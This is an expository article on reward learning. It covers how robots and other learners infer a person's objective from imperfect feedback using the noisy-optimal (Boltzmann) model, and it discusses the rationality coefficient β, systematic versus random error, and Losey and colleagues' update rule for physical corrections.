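# Treating human feedback as noisy evidence of what a person wants

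## Inferring what a person wants from imperfect feedback

Reward learning is the area of machine learning and robotics in which a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour. Designers use it because they can rarely fully specify in advance how a task should be done. The system starts with an uncertain estimate of the person's aims and refines it when the person performs the task, picks the better of two attempts, pushes the robot's arm aside, or presses the off switch. People do all of these things imperfectly, so the system needs a model of how a person's wishes lead to their behaviour, including their mistakes.

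In an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, so high that a slip would break the cup. The user pushes the arm down, which brings the cup closer to the table but also tilts it, which she did not intend. Conventional controllers learn nothing from the push. They give way while her hand is on the arm and then return to the planned path, so she has to push again a moment later. A robot that took the push at face value would infer that she likes her coffee carried low and at an angle. Most of the field instead treats such a push as fallible evidence about an aim that the robot cannot observe.

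### A hidden objective and four kinds of evidence

Losey and colleagues describe the user's aim as a reward function, a score that is higher the better the robot behaves. They build the score from features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour. In their experiments with the cup, the features are the length of the path, the distance from the table and the orientation of the cup. Each feature has a weight, and the list of weights is θ (theta). For a whole movement,

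reward = θ₁ × (feature 1) + θ₂ × (feature 2) + θ₃ × (feature 3).

The person knows the weights θ, at least in the sense that she can tell a better movement from a worse one. The robot can measure the features but does not have the weights. If it did, it could plan the best movement without help. Learning the weights is therefore more useful than copying the path into which the user pushed the arm, because the robot can apply them in new situations. For example, a robot that has learned a weight that favors staying close to one table will also carry the cup low over a second table, without further instruction from the user.

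Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one scheme covers most forms of evidence about θ. The learner treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, called the choice set, and translates each option into a movement whose reward it can compute. Four kinds of feedback matter most here.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | The movement that each option stands for |
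|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any movement she could have performed | The movement itself |
| Comparison | Either of two movements that the system shows her | The movement itself |
| Correction | Any push she could have given at that moment | The planned movement, bent smoothly through the point to which she pushed the arm |
| Switching off | The switch, or leaving the robot alone | For the switch, the movement so far and then standing still; otherwise the planned movement |

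This scheme treats switching the robot off as a comparison in which the person preferred a robot standing still to whatever was about to happen. It does so even though switching off looks like the poorest of the four signals, since it doesn't indicate what the robot should have done.

How much a learner can infer from a choice depends on the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot must reach a goal and a rug lies in the way. In a comparison, choosing the path around the rug instead of the path over it rules out every θ that favours walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more, because the person could also have shown a path that never reached the goal. However, the system shows the person the whole choice set only in a comparison. For a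 demonstration or a push, the learner has to assume what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to wrong inferences.

To use a choice as evidence, the learner needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a person with a given θ would have made that choice. The learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each candidate θ before any feedback. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each θ's prior probability by the likelihood of the choice under that θ and rescaling the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. With several pieces of feedback, the likelihoods multiply, provided that the pieces are independent of one another given θ.

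Many systems compute only a maximum-likelihood estimate, the single θ under which the observed choices are most probable, rather than the posterior. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) notes that this scales better to large problems. However, a single estimate doesn't show how sure the learner should be.

### The noisy-optimal model

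The usual likelihood goes by several names, among them Boltzmann-rational and noisily rational. The name here is the noisy-optimal model. It gives the probability that a person with weights θ picks option c from the choice set:

P(c | θ) = exp(β × reward of c) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options.

A person is more likely to choose a better option, and her odds of choosing it over a worse one grow exponentially with the difference in reward. She can still choose badly, but she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. With two options and β = 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time if its reward is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher and 95% if it is three units higher.

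The rationality coefficient β sets how reliable the learner assumes the person is. At β = 0, every option is equally probable regardless of its reward, so choices carry no information. The controller that returns to its old path after a push behaves as if β were 0 because, as Losey and colleagues note, treating pushes as random disturbances means giving them all the same probability. As β goes to infinity, the person always picks the best option. Each choice then becomes a hard constraint, as Jeon and colleagues show. The learner keeps only the values of θ under which the chosen option scores at least as high as every alternative, so a single mistaken choice can permanently exclude the true θ.

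An example shows how much depends on intermediate values of β. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a person. In the first, the person prefers option A to option B by one unit of reward, and in the second, she prefers B to A by one unit. The learner starts with even odds. Each time the person chooses A, the odds for the first hypothesis are multiplied by exp(β), and each time she chooses B, they are divided by exp(β). If she chooses A five times and B twice, the two B's cancel two of the A's, and the odds become exp(3β).

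| β that the learner assumes | Chance that she picks the option she prefers | Odds that she prefers A | Probability that she prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |

Every row has the same seven choices and the same maximum-likelihood estimate, except at β = 0, where the two hypotheses tie. The learner's confidence differs from row to row. At odds of 403 to 1, it has little reason to ask again, while at 4.5 to 1 another question is probably worth the person's time. At infinite β the calculation breaks down, because every A rules out one hypothesis and every B rules out the other.

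The formula does not determine which row is right. If she does prefer A, she chose wrongly two times out of seven, and the β that best fits that rate is about 0.92, which gives odds of roughly 16 to 1. But seven choices are little evidence of anyone's reliability, and the calculation assumes the very preference the learner is trying to establish. Also, β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A value of β is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed, as the one-unit difference fixes it here.

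Instead of estimating β, earlier work tended either to leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or to fix one value for every kind of feedback, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022). But people probably make more mistakes when steering a robot arm through a whole task than when saying which of two movements looks better, because steering can be much harder. The paper also shows that the pattern in the table is general, with the posterior concentrating on fewer reward functions as the assumed β rises. If the person is less reliable than the assumed β implies, the learner becomes overconfident.

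### Random error, systematic error and misspecification

The user who tilts the cup could be making a random or a systematic error. The error is random if her wrist turns the cup to the left on one push and to the right on the next. Over many pushes, these tilts cancel while the downward motion adds up. But if the way she sits makes every downward push tip the cup towards her, the error is systematic, and it adds up just as the downward motion does.

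Losey and colleagues built a mistake of this second sort into one of their simulations. The simulated person wants the cup closer to the table. Her pushes vary randomly, but the researchers shifted the centre of the pushes from the ideal push towards her body, so she tends to pull the robot closer to herself by accident. They call this person noisy, although strictly only the random variation is noise and the shift is a systematic error.

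More data reduces the effect of random scatter but can make a systematic shift worse. Suppose that, of the two options, the person really prefers B, but a habit makes her choose A five times in seven. After seventy choices, she has picked A fifty times and B twenty times. A low β delays the false conclusion that she prefers A but doesn't prevent it. Even with the cautious setting of β = 0.5, the odds in favor of that conclusion are by then exp(15), or about 3.3 million to 1.

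Habits of this kind are well documented. Hong and colleagues mention giving too much weight to the near future, undue optimism, and false beliefs about how a machine will respond. Such false beliefs matter a good deal in robotics. An operator who does not know the controls of a robot arm may steer it badly, and a learner that treats her steering as evidence of where she wants the arm to go can infer the wrong goal.

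Misspecification is a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the person, which makes it different from both random and systematic error. Hong and colleagues measure it as the gap between the probabilities the learner's model assigns to a person's actions and the probabilities with which she actually takes them. A systematic error need not cause misspecification. If the robot's model accounted for this user's habit of tipping every cup ten degrees towards herself, the robot could subtract the ten degrees and learn from the rest. Purely random error does cause misspecification whenever β is wrong, for instance when the learner's model predicts one slip in ten from a person who makes four.

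The mismatch can also lie in what the person wants. Losey and colleagues assume that the robot already has the relevant features and lacks only their weights. Suppose that the user pushes the arm sideways to keep the coffee away from her laptop, but the robot measures only height, tilt and path length. No value of θ can represent her reason. A learner that has to explain the push will attribute it to one of those features, and may become confident in a wrong conclusion about how she likes her cups held.

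### Where the model comes from

The noisy-optimal formula reached robotics from statistics and psychology. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive score and set the chance that one item beats another equal to its score divided by the sum of the two. With exp(β × reward) as the score, this is the noisy-optimal model for two options. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce treated larger sets, starting from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assumed that the expert was optimal. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed the expert to make mistakes. In their model, an action's probability grows exponentially with the total reward it could lead to, and a parameter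 in the role of β sets their confidence in the expert. They computed a posterior because many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. A year later Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same exponential form for whole paths from the principle of maximum entropy. They collected more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, and fitted θ by maximum likelihood to a fifth of the remaining trips. On the held-out trips, the model's most probable route covered about 79% of the distance the driver took, against 72% for a prediction based on expected travel times. Their formula has no separate β, so the overall size of the weights has to express how consistent the drivers were.

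Researchers disagree about what to do with a model that is useful but known to be wrong. Some would keep it and treat mistakes as random noise, provided that β is estimated from data on how reliably people give each kind of feedback, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend. Others would replace it with explicit models of systematic error. In support of this approach, Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 result from Chan and colleagues that a learner with an accurate model of a person's irrationality can sometimes infer her reward better than it could from an expert who makes no mistakes. Still others distrust any fixed model of the person. They would have the learner keep a running estimate, called situational confidence, of how well any objective it can represent explains the person's feedback, so that it learns little from a push that none of them explains.

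## The case for treating mistakes as random noise

Researchers who keep the noisy-optimal model generally accept that people's mistakes follow patterns, but they argue that a designer rarely knows the pattern for a particular person. Without that knowledge, using the exponential formula adds the fewest assumptions to what the designer does know. The formula also covers almost any kind of feedback and leads to a learning problem that is easy to solve, and the designer can measure its one free parameter, β.

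### The distribution with the fewest assumptions

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a modest assumption, the economist Herbert Simon's proposal that people satisfice, meaning they settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. The derivation represents this idea with a single number, ε (epsilon), the amount by which the average reward of a person's choices falls short of the best reward available.

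Many patterns of choice produce the same shortfall. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0 units, and the person earns about 1.58 units on average. She might pick the best option 79% of the time and the worst 21%, and never pick the middle one. She might also pick the three options 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A designer who knows only the average has no reason to believe that she avoids the middle option. Under the principle of maximum entropy, which goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, the designer should therefore assume the pattern that spreads the probabilities as evenly as the known average allows. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures this spread. It is about 0.5 for the first pattern and about 0.8 for the second, the highest value possible for this average.

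To find that pattern in general, write p(c) for the probability of option c and r(c) for its reward. The designer maximises the entropy under two constraints: the probabilities must sum to one, and Σ p(c) r(c) must equal the person's average reward. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here λ to the sum and β to the average reward, and sets the derivative with respect to every p(c) to zero:

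−log p(c) − 1 + λ + β r(c) = 0.

Solving for p(c) gives exp(β r(c)) times exp(λ − 1). The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every option and only scales the probabilities to sum to one, so p(c) is proportional to exp(β r(c)), which is the noisy-optimal formula.

In this derivation, β is the multiplier on the reward constraint, and the shortfall ε determines its value. In the example, an average of 1.58 units corresponds to β = 1. As the shortfall shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. A person who chooses at random among the three options earns 1 unit on average, which corresponds to β = 0. Someone who averages less has a negative β.

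Economists derive the same formula differently, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses their derivation to describe people who compare a language model's answers. The person perceives each option's reward with an error added and picks the option that looks best. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, her choice probabilities are those of the noisy-optimal model, and β is one divided by the scale of the errors. This derivation makes it clearer that "random" errors must be unrelated across options and have the same spread whatever the options look like. Someone who overrates every movement that passes close to her body breaks both conditions.

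### One formula for every kind of feedback

In Jeon, Milli and Dragan's scheme, reward-rational choice, a rule called the grounding turns each option into a movement. In a comparison, the options are already movements, so the grounding leaves them unchanged.

The grounding treats a press of the off switch as a preference for standing still over the rest of the plan. Suppose the rest of the plan is worth 3 units less than standing still under one candidate θ, and 3 units more under another. At β = 1, the person presses the switch with a probability of 95% if the first θ is correct and 5% if the second is, so a single press multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 20. Not pressing the switch shifts the odds by the same factor the other way, at least if the person was watching.

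A correction is harder to ground because a push moves the arm at one instant, whereas the reward scores a whole movement. The learner considers all the movements that start and end where the plan did and pass through the point to which she pushed the arm. It keeps the one closest to the plan, and measures closeness in a way that ties neighbouring points together. The result is

new movement = planned movement + A⁻¹ × push,

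where the matrix A sets how stiffly the points hang together. A downward push of ten centimetres then also lowers the stretches just before and just after it, by amounts that fade with distance. The likelihood weighs the reward of this bent movement against the rewards of the movements that other pushes would have produced.

Designers could also read the same push as a comparison between the planned movement and the bent one, as Jeon and colleagues point out. The learner would then conclude only that the bent movement is better. If the choice set includes every possible push, it also learns from her stopping at ten centimetres instead of twenty. This extra information depends on the assumption that she could easily have pushed further and chose not to.

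Some groundings depart from the literal meaning of the feedback. Experiments show that people praise or punish a robot for doing better or worse than they expected, so a punishment stands for a preference for the expected movement over the actual one. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" stands for all the movements that stay off the rug, and the learner scores it by their average reward. A reward function that an engineer writes also counts as a choice. It stands for the behaviour it produces in the environments where she tested it, which leaves the learner suitably unsure about environments she never saw.

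Because the likelihoods all have the same form, a robot can combine a demonstration, three pushes and a press of the off switch in a single posterior, with a separate β for each. Later work on mixed feedback takes the same approach. For example, *MAVRL* (2026) tests its method for learning from several feedback types on simulated people whose demonstrations and comparisons have separate βs.

### Why the learning problem is easy

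Write φ(c) for the features of the movement that option c stands for, so that its reward is θ·φ(c). The logarithm of the likelihood is then

log P(c | θ) = β θ·φ(c) − log Σ exp(β θ·φ(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The first term is linear in θ. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and subtracting it leaves a concave function, a hill with no lesser peaks on which an algorithm could get stuck. The slope of the hill has a simple form as well:

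gradient = β × (features of the chosen option − expected features),

where the expected features are the average over all the options, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them at the current θ. The learner raises the weight of a feature when the person chose more of it than the model predicted, and lowers the weight when she chose less.

Two comparisons with the coffee cup illustrate the rule. The features are height and tilt, in arbitrary units, and the learner starts with both weights at zero. The user first chooses between a low, tilted movement (height 1, tilt 1) and a high, level one (height 3, tilt 0). At zero weights the model gives each a probability of one half, so the expected height is 2 and the expected tilt is 0.5. She picks the low movement, and the gradient is β × (−1, +0.5). Following it would lower the weight on height, but would also spuriously raise the weight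 on tilt. In the next comparison the low movement is level (1, 0) and the high one is tilted (3, 1). She again picks the low one, and at the same starting weights the gradient is β × (−1, −0.5). The two gradients sum to β × (−2, 0), so the spurious evidence about tilt cancels while the evidence about height doubles.

The gradient also shows exactly when random errors cancel. Summed over many choices, it is zero when the average features of the person's choices equal the average the model predicts. The learner therefore recovers the true θ if the person's choices have, on average, the features the model predicts at the true θ, and if the options vary enough to tell the features apart. The errors do not have to centre on the best option. For example, a user who wants the cup as low as possible can err only upwards, because the table is in the way, so her average choice is too high. A learner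 that took this average as the user's aim would conclude that she likes some clearance. The noisy-optimal learner predicts the same upward scatter from a person who wants no clearance.

The math is less convenient when the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, because the likelihood can then have several peaks. Demonstrations are also harder to handle, because the sum over options covers every movement the person could have made, and researchers have to approximate it. If there is only one kind of feedback and the weights can take any size, a wrong β makes the maximum-likelihood weights too large or too small but keeps the right proportions between them, because β and θ enter the formula as a product. This no longer holds when the designer fixes the overall size of the weights, or when the learner pools several kinds of feedback and β determines how much a demonstration counts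 relative to a comparison.

### Measuring β

Ghosal and colleagues studied these harder conditions. In their procedure, the person first gives feedback on a calibration task for which the researchers tell her the reward. Only β is then unknown, and they choose the value that makes her feedback most probable. Setting the derivative of that probability to zero shows that, at the best β, the average reward the model predicts equals the average reward she actually earned, so calibration measures the quantity that the maximum-entropy derivation takes as given.

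Their simulated tasks used a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours. The reward gave each colour a weight, and the overall size of the weights was fixed. The learner calibrated β on four reward functions, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then inferred a new reward function from five more pieces. The researchers scored it by regret, where 0 means a robot optimising the learned reward does as well as possible and 1 means it does no better than a robot moving at random. They compared the fitted β with a default of β = 1 and with an oracle given an exact model of how the simulated person behaved.

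When the simulated people followed the noisy-optimal formula, the fitted learner did about as well as the oracle, while the default did much worse with very noisy people. Setting β too high hurt performance more than setting it too low. A person who never errs always chooses the best option under her true reward, so that reward remains a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β, and a low setting only makes the learner less confident. But if she chooses an option one unit worse than the best, the probability of that choice under her true reward is at most 61% at β = 0.5 and at most 0.7% at β = 5, so at the high setting a single mistake nearly rules out her true reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who cannot measure β to guess low.

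More surprisingly, fitting β can also help when people's errors are systematic. The researchers simulated people who undervalued later rewards, paid attention mainly to intense moments, or misjudged the chances of a good outcome. No value of β describes such people correctly, but fitting β to their demonstrations still reduced regret for the first two biases. When a simulated person had both, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle. Fitting β therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between the default and the oracle, although the exact fraction is uncertain because the standard errors were between 0.08 and 0.12.

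Fitting β helps here because it makes the learner more cautious. A biased person earns less reward in calibration, which lowers β, so the learner draws weaker conclusions from her behavior. The fitted β still doesn't indicate the direction of her errors. Another of the paper's experiments supports this reading. With short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default learner closer to the fitted one, and raising it to 5 made the default learner worse. Caution is also most valuable when data are scarce, and these learners had five pieces of feedback. The experiments do not show that fitting β would still help a learner with five hundred.

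Fitting β brought no improvement for optimism or pessimism about outcomes. The best β varied between reward functions, so a value calibrated on one task did not carry over to the next. When the bias was extreme, every candidate reward function explained the behaviour about equally badly, so the learner could not distinguish between them.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the marker continue in its last direction if the participant pressed no key in time. Participants had unlimited time for comparisons. Fitting β on four reward functions and testing on the fifth improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people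 answered almost perfectly. The sample is small. Participants could also see the reward function on the screen, so the study measured how reliably people carry out an aim they are given. It did not measure how reliably they express their own wishes, for which researchers have no known right answers to use for calibration.

### When a comparison tells more than a demonstration

β also matters for deciding what to ask. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, a learner did best to request demonstrations early, when it knew little, and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on the person. With the same β for both kinds of feedback, demonstrations were more informative for reliable people and comparisons for unreliable ones.

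The size of the choice set explains much of this. Suppose a person has β = 1 and the best movement is five units better than any other. When she compares it with one poor movement, she picks the best one 99% of the time. If she has to produce the best movement herself when a thousand poor ones are also possible, the formula gives her only a 13% chance, because the poor movements together outweigh the good one. With a comparison, the system can also choose two movements whose difference will reveal something about her preferences, while an unreliable demonstrator will often produce a movement that reveals little. But a comparison can test a feature she doesn't care about, whereas a demonstration doesn't require the system to guess which features matter to her.

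When people are more reliable in one kind of feedback than in the other, using the same default β for both leads to poor questions as well as poor interpretations. In one simulation, where the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, having the correct values when choosing questions was especially important. In the user study, too, fitting β made the clearest difference when the system chose which kind of feedback to use (p = 0.0001). The advice to guess low is less helpful here because a uniformly low β would make the system favour comparisons, which suits people who demonstrate badly but may make too little use of those who demonstrate well.

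### The objection that people are not Boltzmann distributions

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the model is too simple for systems that learn from real users. "Boltzmann distribution" is the physicists' name for the exponential formula. They hold that a model of the person has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may give near-perfect demonstrations where a novice cannot, but the novice may still be good at judging other people's demonstrations. A doctor will probably check the output of a medical system more carefully than the average user checks a phone assistant. Users also learn, tire and lose interest during an interaction, while most models of them stay the same. The paper is a position statement and reports no experiments. Lindner and El-Assady grant that researchers use simple models mainly because they make learning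 tractable.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) concedes the point about nuance but defends the model for capturing one important pattern, that people make more mistakes when two options are close in reward. Much of the objection is to using a single β for everyone and everything, which a designer can stop doing while keeping the formula.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for change over time by modelling a user who is still finding out what she likes. It replaces the true reward in the formula with her current estimate of it, and assumes that her total error grows more slowly than the number of her choices. Her average error then shrinks towards zero, so early mistakes matter less and less, even if they all lean one way. The model does not cover a user who is getting tired.

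Differences between people are harder to capture with β. Earlier methods let β vary between annotators, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. If several people share the same reward, the more consistent ones can have a higher β. But if each person has a different reward, their choices show only the product of β and reward, so a careful person with mild preferences can't be distinguished from a careless person with strong ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* instead represents the differences in the reward, by giving each person their own weights on a shared set of basic reward functions.

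The most fine-grained version, from robotics, is *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which gives every feature its own β in every comparison. If the robot is unsure how far it should stay from people, it tells the user so and asks her to concentrate on that distance. It then sets β to zero for all the other features, on the assumption that she ignored them. In a study with 12 participants, these explanations significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions. The study does not test the assumption about β on its own, because the explanations changed both the participants' attention and the robot's model of it. Some participants disliked the restriction, and one preferred to balance the features herself. Answers about one feature alone also give the robot no information about how to trade it off against the rest, and in some simulated settings in the paper,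 the learned reward got worse as such answers accumulated.

Horter and colleagues adjusted β for each comparison in the preference training of a language model. They used a second language model to estimate how likely it was that the preferred answer reflected a cognitive bias, and lowered β as this estimate rose. In their main test, simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with a fixed β gave the right answer about 1.7% of the time at each of the four values tested, compared with 67.6% for the model trained with the adjusted β. The improvement depended on how well the second model detected the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four on which it did little better than guessing. Although the formula still contains a β, this method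 no longer treats mistakes as random noise, because β now depends on the second model's assessment of which mistakes people make.

The claim to make the fewest assumptions has the same limit. Maximum entropy gives the least committal distribution for a designer who knows only the person's average reward. If she also knows that this user's pushes tilt the cup by a certain amount on average, the principle requires her to add that fact as another constraint, and the exponent becomes β × reward + μ × tilt, where μ (mu) is the new multiplier. But tilt is also one of the features in the reward, so a habit of tilting the cup and a liking for tilted cups affect the exponent in the same way, and she can't tell them apart however many pushes she observes. She could separate them with a calibration task in which she tells the user to keep the cup level, because any remaining tilt must then come from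 the habit.

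## Learning an objective from a physical correction

A robot that learns from a push must update its weights within a fraction of a second, while it is still moving. Losey and colleagues simplified the noisy-optimal model so that the update takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for each feature. Their 2021 paper combines a 2017 conference paper that introduced the update rule and a 2018 conference paper that restricted it to one feature per push, because a push usually changes more than the person intends.

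### From a push to new weights

In the exact version of the problem, the robot knows its own position and speed but not θ, and every push is an observation of θ. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. The probability of a push grows exponentially with the total reward that would follow if the robot behaved perfectly from then on. The reward includes a penalty on the person's force, so that the robot does not rely on her to do the work. Computing these totals is far too slow for a moving arm. Solvers of the time needed more than a second for toy problems whose state was described by four numbers, and an arm with seven joints needs fourteen, plus the unknown weights.

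Losey and colleagues therefore let the robot plan as if it were about to learn θ at the next moment. This separates planning from estimation, so the robot never chooses a movement just to provoke an informative push. It also keeps only the most probable θ instead of a full posterior and reasons about whole movements instead of single motor commands.

When the user pushes the arm, the robot first bends its planned movement through the point she pushed it to, using the smooth deformation described earlier. Losey and colleagues call the result the intended trajectory, the movement she would have liked the robot to make. Its shape depends partly on the designer's choice of the stiffness matrix A. If a user wants the cup low all the way across the table but pushes only once, the intended trajectory has a dip in it.

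The robot then applies the noisy-optimal model to the intended trajectory:

P(intended | planned, θ) ∝ exp(reward of intended − λ × distance²),

where the distance is between the intended and the planned movement, and λ (lambda) sets how reluctant the person is to make large corrections. To turn this into a probability, the robot would have to divide by the sum of the same expression over every movement she could have intended. Laplace's method avoids the sum by replacing the exponent with a quadratic curve around one point, which turns the sum into the area under a bell curve. Losey and colleagues choose the planned movement as that point. The distance there is zero, so the exponent is simply the reward of the planned movement, and the likelihood becomes

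P(intended | planned, θ) ≈ exp(reward of intended − reward of planned − λ × distance²).

This would be accurate if the bell curve peaked at the planned movement and had the same width for every θ. Neither condition holds exactly, because the planned movement is the best one under the robot's old weights, which the person is trying to change.

The last ingredient is a prior, a bell curve around the robot's initial weights with variance α. Write ΔΦ for the features of the intended trajectory minus those of the planned one. The logarithm of the posterior after several pushes is then, apart from terms without θ,

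θ · (sum of all ΔΦ) − |θ − initial θ|² / 2α.

Setting its derivative to zero gives θ = initial θ + α × (sum of all ΔΦ), or, one push at a time,

new θ = old θ + α × ΔΦ.

The exact noisy-optimal gradient has the same form, except that it subtracts the features the model expects on average. This update subtracts the features of the planned movement instead, so a weight rises if the intended trajectory has more of its feature than the plan. The update also omits β, which would multiply ΔΦ, so doubling β would have the same effect as doubling the step size α. A designer who picks α is therefore also deciding how far to trust the user's pushes.

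With the exact likelihood, which has a peak, learning slows as the model gets better at predicting the person's choices. The approximate log-likelihood is linear in θ, so it has no peak, and the weights would keep growing for as long as the person kept pushing the same way. In practice, the growth stops because the robot plans a new movement after every update and the person lets go once she likes what it does.

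Losey and colleagues' design helps the person correcting the robot notice when she can stop. The arm follows its plan like a mass on a spring, and the robot always replans from the start of the task instead of from where she is holding the arm. If she holds the arm away from the new plan, she feels it pull and can judge from the pull whether the robot still needs correcting.

In a small simulation with two candidate values of θ, where a full Bayesian calculation was feasible, the rule performed only slightly worse than that calculation. When the simulated person followed the noisy-optimal model, the rule's normalised regret was 0.62, against 0.55 for the full calculation. Another simulation compared learning the weights with simply adopting the intended trajectory as the new plan. A simulated user wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. When the robot learned the weights, it avoided the laptop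 by itself after four corrections. The user had to make more corrections when it adopted the trajectory, because each one fixed only a stretch of the path.

### A guarantee for imperfect pushes

The update rule is nearly the same as the preference perceptron, which Shivaswamy and Joachims devised for learning from users who suggest improvements to a system's output. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, place it in a wider family of algorithms and ask how imperfect the corrections can be. They assume that each correction closes at least a fixed fraction, κ (kappa), of the gap in reward between what the robot did and the best it could have done. If κ is 1, every correction points to the best option, while if κ is 0.2, a correction may close only a fifth of the gap.

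Under this assumption, the robot's total shortfall in reward over T corrections is at most a constant times √T/κ, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero as T grows. To prove this for the update rule above, suppose the weights start at zero and let θ* be the true weights.

- Each correction improves the true reward by θ*·ΔΦ, which is at least κ times the shortfall. The learned weights are α times the sum of all ΔΦ, so θ*·θ is at least ακ times the total shortfall.
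- The planned movement is the best one under the current weights, so the intended trajectory cannot score higher under them, and θ·ΔΦ is never positive. Adding α × ΔΦ therefore raises the squared length of θ by at most α²C², where C is the greatest possible length of ΔΦ. After T corrections, θ is no longer than αC√T.
- θ*·θ cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. Hence the total shortfall is at most |θ*| C √T / κ.

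This argument doesn't require errors to be random. A user who tilts the cup the same way on every push satisfies the assumption as long as each push does more good than harm. The tilt can still slow learning, since halving κ doubles the bound. The assumption also becomes harder to meet as the robot improves, because the tilt does the same harm on every push while there is less left to gain. A user who stops pushing when the movement is good enough avoids most of this problem, but one who keeps correcting small faults may not.

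The guarantee concerns how well the robot performs, so the weights can remain wrong wherever the error reduces the reward only slightly. Schmittle and colleagues also note that nobody can calculate κ in practice, because it depends on the reward the robot is trying to learn. They tested their approach on a small simulated car driving through models of houses, with programmed teachers in place of people. When the teacher's objective was for the car to avoid doors, the shortfall came close to zero within 5,000 steps for every kind of feedback they tried. With two more demanding teachers, it levelled off at around 20, which they attribute to the teachers' threshold for stepping in.

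### Unintended learning and the one-feature rule

Losey and colleagues call it unintended learning when a push changes the weight of a feature that the person meant to leave alone. Suppose that the user wants the cup closer to the table. The two features are closeness to the table and tilt of the cup, the true weights are (0.5, 0), and the robot starts at (0, 0) with α = 0.5. A weight of zero gives the robot no reason to tilt the cup, while a positive one makes it tilt the cup on purpose. She pushes the arm down and accidentally tips it, which changes the features by (0.6, 0.25). The rule gives

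(0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.25) = (0.30, 0.125).

The first weight has moved most of the way to its true value, but the robot now also tilts the cup by itself for the rest of the task. It did not do this before she touched it, and she now has to correct it.

To prevent this, Losey and colleagues assume that each push is meant to change only one feature. To infer which one, they consider how the features of the robot's own best movement would change if one weight increased slightly. A perfect push aimed at that weight would change the features in the same direction. They model the probability that the person was aiming at a given weight as growing exponentially with how well the actual change aligns with this ideal direction. Calculating the ideal directions in real time is too slow, so they assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature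 that changed most. In the example this gives (0.30, 0).

| | All features at once | One feature at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After a push that changes the features by (0.6, 0.25) | (0.30, 0.125) | (0.30, 0) |
| After a second push, by (0.4, 0.17) | (0.50, 0.21) | (0.50, 0) |

The user repeats the same habit in the second push. The original rule now has the right weight for the table but also a weight of 0.21 for tilt, which the user can remove only by straightening the cup without raising it. The one-feature rule has reached the true weights.

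The restriction filters out a systematic error without needing to know its direction, but only if the error is smaller than the intended change. If her wrist turns so much that the push changes the features by (0.25, 0.6), the one-feature rule gives (0, 0.30), which reflects only the mistake. The original rule would at least have reached 0.125 for the table. Which change is smaller also depends on the units of measurement, so Losey and colleagues scale all features to be equally sensitive. The one-feature rule also ignores half of the correction when a user deliberately lowers and straightens the cup in one motion, so she must push again.

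In the simulation with the person who tends to pull the arm towards her body, the features were closeness to the table and closeness to the person, again with true weights of (0.5, 0). When the simulated pushes were perfect, the two rules behaved identically. When they were noisy and biased, the person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 timesteps with the original rule and 3.56 with the one-feature rule, about a third fewer. With the original rule, the robot learned early to stay close to her, and she spent much of the second half of the task undoing that.

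### Two user studies

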